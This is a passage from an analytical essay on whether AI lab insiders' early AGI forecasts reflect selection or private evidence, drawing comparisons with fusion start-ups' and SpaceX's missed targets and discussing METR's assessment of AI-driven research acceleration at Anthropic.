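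The companies also think they need more money than they did. In 2025 the median company wanted another $694 million to build its first commercial plant. In 2026, after a record year of fundraising, the median was $1.2 billion. Some companies may have learned that the job is harder than they thought, which would be private evidence for longer timelines. A change in the mix of companies may also have moved the average. At least 33 of the 56 in this year's survey were not among the 23 in the first.

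### Targets and forecasts

A company may set a target date to guide its engineers or attract investors, without necessarily expecting to meet it. The 2025 survey lets us compare targets with expectations, because the FIA asked companies about both their own plants and the industry.

In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 31 of 41 companies said they would deliver power to the grid by 2035, but only 24 of 45 thought the first plant anywhere would do so by then. A company that truly expects to deliver power by 2035 must also expect the first plant to do so by then.

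The two groups of respondents were not identical, which the FIA gives as the reason its charts differ. Even so, at least seven of the 31 companies must either have skipped the question about the industry or contradicted themselves. Only eight companies in the survey skipped it, so for the answers to be consistent, at least seven of those eight would have to be among the 31, which is possible but unlikely.

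The industry date ought to be earlier than the typical company's own date, because only one company has to succeed. If each of the 31 had a 10% chance of meeting its date, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%. The chances aren't independent, since most designs face the same problems with materials and fuel, but this can only bring the industry date closer to the companies' own dates, not push it past them. The simplest explanation for a later industry date is that many companies gave a target for themselves and something nearer to a forecast for everyone else.

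A project's managers could defend every stage of its schedule and still privately expect to miss the final date. If a project has five stages and each independently has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

Helion Energy has the boldest target, having promised Microsoft at least 50 megawatts from a commercial plant by 2028. According to Realtid's *Rekordår för fusion*, the contract is binding, and Helion could owe penalties if it is late. That makes the date more informative than one given in a presentation, though how much more depends on the size of the penalty. Helion was valued at $15.5 billion in its latest fundraising, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026), and a company worth that much might accept a modest penalty to win a famous first customer.

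*Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists dates that companies have already missed. Helion predicted that it would reach scientific breakeven, where the fusion reaction yields as much energy as goes into the plasma, by 2017. Tri Alpha, now TAE Technologies, promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. Lockheed said in 2014 that it would have a small prototype in five years. Manheimer set out to collect failures, so the list can't show how often companies miss their dates. It does show that companies were setting overly optimistic dates before the recent surge in investment.

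Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded company, has kept a steadier timeline. In December 2024 it aimed to start its first power plant in the early 2030s, and IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026) reports that the company's head gave G20 representatives the same date in September 2026. Its demonstration machine is about three-quarters complete, and the company expects it to produce net fusion energy in 2027, so outsiders will soon have a result to judge.

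Investors may also favour companies that forecast early dates. A start-up that expected its first plant in 2055 would struggle to raise money and might never exist to answer a survey. Two companies in Jones's summary that give dates around 2040 have sources of support besides venture capital. GenF belongs to Thales, a large French defence and electronics group, and Shine Technologies plans to sell medical isotopes long before it generates power. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that dependence on venture capital favours early dates.

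### Researchers outside the companies

The companies' typical answer for the first plant was about 2035. To compare this with public researchers' forecasts, we need their estimates for the same milestone, the first fusion electricity on the grid, rather than for a successful experiment or a competitive industry.

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) fitted curves to statements from 45 publications. They concluded that scientists expected the first grid power in 17.8 years, or about 2040, only five years later than the companies' answer.

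But the review is a poor measure of what scientists believe. Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as forecasts, including one writer's remark that fusion had been 50 years away "since I was a boy". They also counted the US National Academies' recommendations for getting a plant running by 2040 as a 19-year forecast. *Potential Early Markets for Fusion Energy* (2021) quotes the recommendations, which are about what the government and industry "should" do. Another of the 45 entries reports what fusion companies believe. The estimate meant to represent scientists therefore includes some of the companies' optimism and at least one public body's target.

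Takeda and colleagues also say that, thirty years earlier, scientists expected fusion in 19.3 years, or in about 2012. Almost no evidence supports this figure, because only one of the collected statements about first power dates from before 2000. If the figure is right, public researchers were badly wrong too.

Experts convened by Germany's scientific academies were more cautious, estimating that the first prototype or commercial plant would take at least 20 to 25 years, according to acatech, the academy of engineering. That would put it in the mid-2040s at the earliest, about ten years after the companies' date. Most of the experts thought the 10 to 15 years promised by some start-ups unrealistic, according to heise online's *Nuclear fusion*. *Power Generation from Nuclear Fusion Not Expected in the Foreseeable Future* (Wimmers, Böse and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of expert opinion for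 a German economic research institute, found no concrete path to commercial fusion power.

In 1989 a committee led by John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser, said that large-scale commercial use of magnetic fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. That forecast has held up so far. Holdren still warns that enthusiasm about early commercial fusion will lead to disappointment, and he told the Belfer Center that the remaining engineering questions may be as hard as the physics questions that have taken about seventy years.

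None of these sources asked public and private researchers the same question about dates, and no published survey appears to have done so. Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages the EU's contribution to ITER, surveyed both kinds of organisation for its *Stakeholder Survey Analysis* (2025), but it asked about EU strategy. About three-quarters of those who answered its question on ITER supported the EU's plans for it. A few start-ups complained that the strategy treated private industry as subordinate. The 42 respondents included roughly six start-ups and five research institutions, which would have been too few to measure a gap in timelines even if the survey had asked about dates.

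When Takeda polled 4,000 members of the Japanese public on when fusion would first generate electricity, the most common answer, chosen by about 27%, was "within 10 years". So the public isn't clearly more sceptical than the scientists, although the median answer might have been much later, since 73% didn't choose that option. *Is diversity in Delphi panelist groups useful?* (Hussler, Muller and Rondé, 2011) more formally compared a panel of experts with a panel of lay people in a French Delphi survey on the future of nuclear energy. As with the surveys of AI researchers, a difference between the two panels could come from knowledge or from selection.

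### Selected twice

Many fusion scientists chose their field long before anyone offered them shares in a start-up. Carlos Romero Talamás, founder of the start-up Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo in *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that public funding came and went with changes in politics. When funding dried up, many of his colleagues moved to other subjects, and many didn't return when it resumed.

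This attrition had more to do with jobs than with forecasts, but the two may be linked. A physicist who thinks fusion is close has more reason to put up with a bad decade than one who thinks it is a century away. The scientists still in the field when private investors arrived were probably more hopeful, on average, than the full group who had entered it, and the start-ups then hired from among them. Fusion researchers may join a company decades after choosing the field, whereas someone at an AI lab may do both within a few months. A fusion researcher's views before joining a company are therefore, at least in principle, on record.

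The second selection needn't be strong to explain the gap. Suppose that fusion scientists as a whole expect the first grid power in 18 years on average, with a standard deviation of 8 years. If start-ups hired only from the most optimistic three-fifths, their scientists would expect it in about 13 years on average. That five-year difference matches the gap between the companies and Takeda and colleagues' review. For a ten-year gap, roughly the distance to the German panel's earliest date, start-ups would have to hire only from the most optimistic quarter. The standard deviation is a guess, and the people who fill in the FIA's survey may be executives, not scientists.

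Manheimer believes in fusion but not in the companies' dates. He has said that all the private start-ups will fail. In *For a New Department of Energy lab to examine laser fusion* (2025), he calls their promises of grid power in less than a decade "outrageous", yet says he has never wavered in his confidence that fusion is likely to succeed. He came into the field through selection for belief in fusion, but selection for belief in the companies' dates would have left him out. He has a stake in the argument, since he wants a new government laboratory for laser fusion and fears that the start-ups' collapse would damage public programmes.

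Tammy Ma, who directs a fusion institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also believes in fusion without committing to a date. She told Gizmodo that it is worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five". Romero Talamás, who has a company, gives a narrower and earlier date, expecting that within ten years a machine will probably produce more energy than all its equipment consumes.

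Private evidence seems a weaker explanation here than for AI. Fusion companies know more than outsiders about how their own machines perform, but the main obstacles that outsiders name are public, and the companies acknowledge them. In 2025 the companies ranked tritium self-sufficiency and materials that survive neutron bombardment as their top problems for the years after 2030. Tritium is a rare form of hydrogen that most designs use as fuel, so a plant has to breed its own. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory told Gizmodo that nobody has ever bred and recycled tritium at the rates a commercial plant would need.

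A fusion company's private results cover the stages it has reached, while much of the disagreement about dates is about later stages. For example, no company can have secret results about how a working fusion plant holds up over ten years, because no such plant exists. An AI lab can at least run its next model before outsiders see it.

### SpaceX and Mars

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and has always described the settlement of Mars as its purpose. The company's job advertisements also give the "ultimate goal" as "enabling human life on Mars". They appeal to belief as openly as Altman's invitation to come and build AGI, but give no date.

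The dates have come mostly from Musk:

| Announced | Target |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | An uncrewed capsule to Mars as early as 2018 |
| September 2017 | Two cargo ships in 2022 and people in 2024 |
| December 2020 | People on Mars in about 2026 |
| May 2025 | An uncrewed Starship, the company's largest rocket, in late 2026 |
| February 2026 | A city on the Moon first, with work on a Mars city to begin in five to seven years |

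SpaceX cancelled its 2018 Mars mission, and 2022 and 2024 passed without a launch to Mars. Musk's forecasts have been for different milestones, but the wait he expects has barely shortened. In 2017 he expected people to leave for Mars in seven years. In 2020 he expected them to land there in six years, and by 2026 he expected work on a city to start in five to seven years.

Orbital mechanics makes the slips look worse. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight only about once every 26 months, so a rocket that is ready two months late has to wait another two years. One missed window can explain a delay of about two years, but not a crewed landing date that has moved from the mid-2020s into the 2030s.

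These dates are not all the same kind of claim. Musk called the 2022 target "aspirational" when he announced it, which makes it a plan or a pitch. In December 2020 he said he was "highly confident" about landing people in roughly six years, which is a forecast. In May 2025 he gave the uncrewed flight an even chance of leaving on time. That is more useful to outsiders than a bare year, because someone who gives even odds should miss about half the time. Counting all five dates as failed forecasts is slightly unfair to Musk.

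In February 2026, Musk said SpaceX had shifted its focus to the Moon because it could build a self-sustaining city there in less than ten years, whereas Mars would take more than twenty. Ships to the Moon also don't have to wait two years for the planets to line up. He didn't give up on Mars, which was the company's original purpose.

In 2019 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, studied for NASA whether astronauts could fly to Mars by 2033. It found that even a flight into orbit around the planet could not happen before 2037 without large risks to cost and schedule. In 2017 Musk had given 2024 as the date for sending people. Part of the thirteen-year gap arose because the institute was assessing NASA's plans and budgets, while Musk was forecasting for a private company with a different rocket and a greater tolerance for failure.

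We can infer very little about SpaceX employees' beliefs from Musk's targets. Nobody appears to have published a survey of when SpaceX staff expect people to land on Mars. Engineers have good reasons to join that don't depend on when that happens, such as the chance to build reusable rockets and see them fly within months. Someone could design engines there for ten years while privately expecting the first landing in 2060.

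SpaceX's growth suggests that many of its engineers don't need to believe the Mars dates to work there. While the Mars targets slipped, the company learned to land and reuse its boosters and began launching more often than any other company or country. If most of its engineers had joined because they expected people on Mars in 2024, the repeated delays should have driven many of them away. AI researchers, too, can enjoy the work and the pay without sharing the chief executive's timeline. But SpaceX can give doubters useful work for a whole career, because its rockets can launch satellites even if nobody ever goes to Mars.

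## Comparisons that could separate selection from private evidence

Even a perfect poll of lab staff would only measure the insider gap more precisely. To learn what causes it, researchers need to compare people who joined for similar reasons but have seen different things, or people who joined for different reasons but have seen the same things. Six comparisons come close to this:

| Comparison | If selection causes the gap | If private evidence causes it |
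|---|---|---|
| The same people before joining, a year later and after leaving | Early dates from the start, and little change | Ordinary dates at first, then earlier ones |
| Staff who entered a lab through a merger | They keep their old dates | They move towards their new colleagues' dates |
| Staff by when they joined and what they can see | Early recruits expect AGI sooner, whatever their job | People who see unreleased models expect it sooner, whenever they joined |
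| Outsiders with access to a lab | They keep outsiders' dates | They move towards insiders' dates |
| Outsiders after private results come out | No particular movement | They catch up with insiders |
| Scores on short-term forecasts | Insiders are more optimistic about everything | Insiders know which milestones will come and which won't |

The influence of colleagues complicates several of these comparisons, because people who see a lab's private evidence usually also get to know the people who work there.

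### Asking the same people three times

Imagine that a lab offers jobs to 200 researchers and half accept. When they receive the offer, those who accept expect AGI in 2036 on average, and those who decline expect it in 2040. A year later, the averages are 2033 and 2039, so the gap has grown from four years to six. Nothing the recruits learned at work can explain the original four-year gap. Their average forecast has since moved three years earlier, but the average among those who declined also moved one year earlier, presumably because of public news. Working at the lab therefore accounts for only the two years by which the gap grew.

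That two-year shift could still come from either private evidence or colleagues' influence, so the researchers should ask people again after they leave. Former staff still remember the experiments but no longer talk regularly with colleagues who forecast 2029. If their forecasts drift back towards 2035 within a year, and no discouraging news has come out, their colleagues had probably influenced them.

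No lab has published data like this. The large surveys of AI authors mostly reach different people each time. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. If one in ten of those 45 had moved to a frontier lab in between, the comparison would rest on four or five people. Legg's and Kokotajlo's dated forecasts cover more years, but each set comes from one person.

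Departures could easily spoil the study if recruits who come to doubt short timelines quit before the second interview. The researchers would have to keep track of every recruit, including those whose contracts discourage them from talking. They would also have to repeat the question word for word, because the surveys of AI authors show that a change of wording could shift forecasts more than anything the recruits had learned.

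### Staff who never chose the lab

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. Brain's researchers had applied to Google, but the merger moved them into a company whose founders had set out to build AGI. If they still expected AGI much later than DeepMind's original staff two years after the merger, selection would be the likely reason, whereas convergence between the two groups would have come from something that happened at work.

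Nobody has published forecasts from the two groups, but some may exist. The survey of AI authors went out in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023, before and after the merger. Brain's researchers published a great deal at the conferences the survey sampled, so a few of them probably answered both times. The survey team could compare the change in their forecasts with the change among university researchers who also answered twice. The team would need this comparison group because ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and the whole sample's forecast date moved too.

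The merger is a flawed experiment, however, because Brain's staff already had private evidence. They had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had trained some very large ones. Joining DeepMind might have taught them little, so their forecast dates could have stayed the same even if private evidence explained the whole insider gap.

Brain employees who disliked the new goal could leave, and those who stayed would then be a selected group. Medical researchers handle this problem in drug trials by counting every patient they assigned to the drug, including those who stopped taking it. Here, that would mean following everyone who worked at Brain on the day before the merger, wherever they work now.

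### Who joined when, and who sees what

The money that came into the labs after ChatGPT created another comparison. These invented figures show the average number of years until AGI that four groups of staff expect:

| | Researchers who use unreleased models | Staff who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Joined for the mission | 6 | 9 |
| Joined after pay rose | 10 | 13 |

Early recruits expect AGI four years sooner than later recruits with the same access, which looks like selection. Staff who use unreleased models expect it three years sooner than other staff, which looks like private evidence but could also reflect who chooses each profession, since a lab's researchers probably expected AGI sooner than its accountants did before either group saw anything secret. A better test would compare two research teams when only one has the next model, then check whether the other team's forecasts change once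 it gets the model too.

When Anthropic informally polled its staff on Slack, employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Reported productivity rose as staff got access to better models, as the private-evidence explanation predicts.

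They are poor evidence, though, even about the staff's present work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave them very little weight, because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In May, METR (2026) had made similar complaints about another survey of model use at Anthropic, citing its sample size, framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Using a powerful new tool every day may make people overestimate it. Staff with access could then forecast earlier dates than staff without it simply because they overestimate the tool.

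### Letting outsiders in

METR has come closest to testing what happens when outsiders see a lab's confidential information. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw scores for unreleased models and data on training methods and computing power, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. They would have been surprised to find a marked acceleration, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power.

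In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff who had worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the evidence. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This brought them close to the insiders' view. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of their conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

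Selection can't explain why the same people changed their view within eleven weeks. The question was about the speed of research, not the date of AGI, but this is still the best public evidence that a lab has private information that can change informed outsiders' views.

It is harder to say how much of that information was private. Anthropic had already estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, which Infobae reports was higher because it included unreleased models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so someone who had read only Anthropic's public documents could have given an estimate within it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 probably understates what METR learned.

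The evidence Anthropic kept private also made progress look faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it called a higher figure plausible. Narayanan and colleagues described labs that withheld bad news about scaling while their leaders stayed upbeat. Anthropic instead withheld evidence of faster progress, though that is bad news for anyone worried about safety.

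Evaluators are a selected group too. Most people who join an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities already think such abilities may come soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls their community a small world, noting that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and its researchers spent eleven weeks among Anthropic's staff, who may also have influenced their views. Economists who expected AGI in 2050 would provide a better test. If they moved their forecasts ten years earlier after seeing the same data, it would be much harder to attribute the change to selection.

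However, METR does not always accept the company's opinion. In May it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of its February risk report on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

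The labs have since promised more access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as an employee, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. (McCandlish says the eleven-week study was a separate project that began well before this one.)

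OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to.

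These evaluators are there to check safety, not to forecast AGI, but asking them for an AGI date before they start and again when they finish would take little effort. METR's other researchers could serve as a comparison group. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that these researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, can't see what the embedded team sees. Both groups chose the same employer, so selection into METR couldn't explain why their dates moved apart. Six people are too few to detect a small shift, but a shift of several years might show.

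The labs' choice of evaluators could still bias the result. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture sells Anthropic's products, so it has its own reasons to believe in them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties.

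### When private results become public

If private evidence causes the gap, outsiders' forecasts should catch up once they see what insiders saw first.

The AI authors' forecasts have moved in that direction. Between the 2022 and December 2024 surveys, their expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 18. Experts don't usually revise their dates this way. Alexander compared the authors' answers on specific milestones in 2016 and 2022 and found that the median date had moved three years later over those six years. He suspects that many people choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as 30 years, and repeat it whenever they are asked. That habit would push the date later with each survey, so the move from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is remarkable.

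Insiders' correct forecasts don't show that they had private evidence, because a correct hunch would have looked the same. Timing could separate the two explanations. Insiders who learned something should have shortened their timelines some months before the product came out, and outsiders should have shortened theirs afterwards. Insiders with a hunch would have forecast an early date all along. Checking this requires dated, month-by-month forecasts from inside the labs, which outsiders don't have.

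Forecasts on Metaculus have recently moved away from those of insiders. According to 80,000 Hours, its users in February 2026 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, two years later than their estimate a year earlier. Their date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone that includes passing a university entrance exam and playing video games, also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. Both questions have odd requirements (the harder one includes robotics), so the later dates may reflect those requirements more than AI in general. But METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up after October 2025. If that is right, some Metaculus users were moving their dates later while insiders saw progress speed up.

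METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, and some forecasters reacted within days. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of the group, giving this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group now expects it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

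These forecasters already had short timelines, so their reaction is weak evidence about outsiders in general. Mother Jones reports that some people who had been more sceptical also partly changed their minds, while one sceptic of an intelligence explosion objected that METR's account "is missing too much". Redactions make this comparison hard to interpret, because an outsider whose forecast doesn't change may have found the evidence weak or may never have seen it. The next answers from LEAP's panel and the AI authors will be more informative, because those groups include many people who don't follow every announcement from the labs.

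Outsiders can make the test fairer by saying in advance what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this. Its author expected AI to be able to take over a lab's coding in about four years. He would cut that to about 1.3 years if he came to believe that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making its technical employees work four times as fast, though he thought this very unlikely. METR's finding doesn't clearly meet that condition, because it measured the models' progress rather than the staff's speed. But a forecaster who has named a condition and a number can't easily ignore the result or claim afterwards to have expected it.

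### Scoring short-term forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, but shorter-term forecasts resolve every year. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses.

Outside experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. By Alexander's count, the experts surveyed in 2022 gave dates for nine milestones that AI had already reached or soon reached, and all nine dates were too late. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order poorly. The correlation between the tasks they expected AI to achieve soonest and the tasks it did achieve was only 0.1 to 0.2.

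OpenAI's staff probably knew in the summer of 2022 that some of those forecasts were wrong, which would be private evidence. But the experts also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already publicly reached. They expected AI to beat professional poker players in 2027, for example, though a program had done so in 2019. They could have avoided that mistake by following the news more closely, without access to a lab. Some of what looks like insiders' private knowledge may therefore come from paying closer attention to public results.

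LEAP's experts also seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, since by May 2026 AI could complete software tasks almost as long as those they expected it to complete at the end of the year.

Forecasters with short timelines have erred in the other direction. Seven months after the scenario *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo thought it had been too fast. A year later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range is wide, and at its low end that lead would shrink and might vanish. Still, the scenario now looked too slow, so a single score at either date would have been misleading.

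METR's study also surprised more cautious forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The result did not surprise thezvi, by his own account, but people who always expect fast progress will never be surprised by it, whether or not they are well informed.

Correctly predicting that a milestone will be reached does little to show whether a forecaster is informed or merely optimistic. A constant optimist might give every milestone a 90% chance, while an informed forecaster who has seen a lab's failed experiments gives 90% only when the evidence supports it. If both give a milestone 90% and it happens, the success is no reason to prefer either of them, because they predicted it with equal confidence.

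For the next milestone the optimist again says 90%, but the informed forecaster says 30%, and it doesn't happen. The optimist had left a 10% chance of failure and the informed forecaster 70%. The evidence therefore favours the informed forecaster by

0.7 / 0.1 = 7 to 1.

(If the milestone had happened, the evidence would have favoured the optimist by 0.9/0.3, or three to one.)

Selection makes this harder, because it fills the lab with optimists. If nine out of ten employees are constant optimists and one is informed, the odds that an employee picked at random is informed start at 1 to 9. After one failure that the employee rated at 30%, the odds rise to 7 to 9, or about 44%. A second such failure brings them to 49 to 9, or about 84%.

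If ten milestones in a row all happen, an optimist who gave each of them 90% beats a sceptic who gave each 50% by about 357 to 1. But an informed forecaster who also said 90% every time would score the same as the optimist. The years since 2022 have been mostly a run of successes, so the insiders' good record against outside panels is weak evidence that they had insight.

To find out whether lab staff have private evidence, outsiders would have to ask them which things will *not* work in the next year, and compare their answers with those of equally enthusiastic people outside the labs. Both groups would need to give probabilities or ranges, which people do badly. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked his readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so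 narrow and so scattered that at most half of them can turn out to be right. He could see this overconfidence two years before the answer was due, and he found it among both enthusiasts and sceptics.

The labs already make forecasts that could help separate selection from private evidence. The data Anthropic showed METR included predictions of how a future model would score. If Anthropic gave such predictions to an evaluator before each training run, the evaluator could publish their accuracy without revealing anything about the method. The evaluator would have to include abandoned runs, since a lab that reports only its finished models will look like a better forecaster than it is. Accurate predictions would show that insiders can predict how their next model will score, but they might still be no better than anyone else at predicting AGI, which depends on several models that nobody has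 built.
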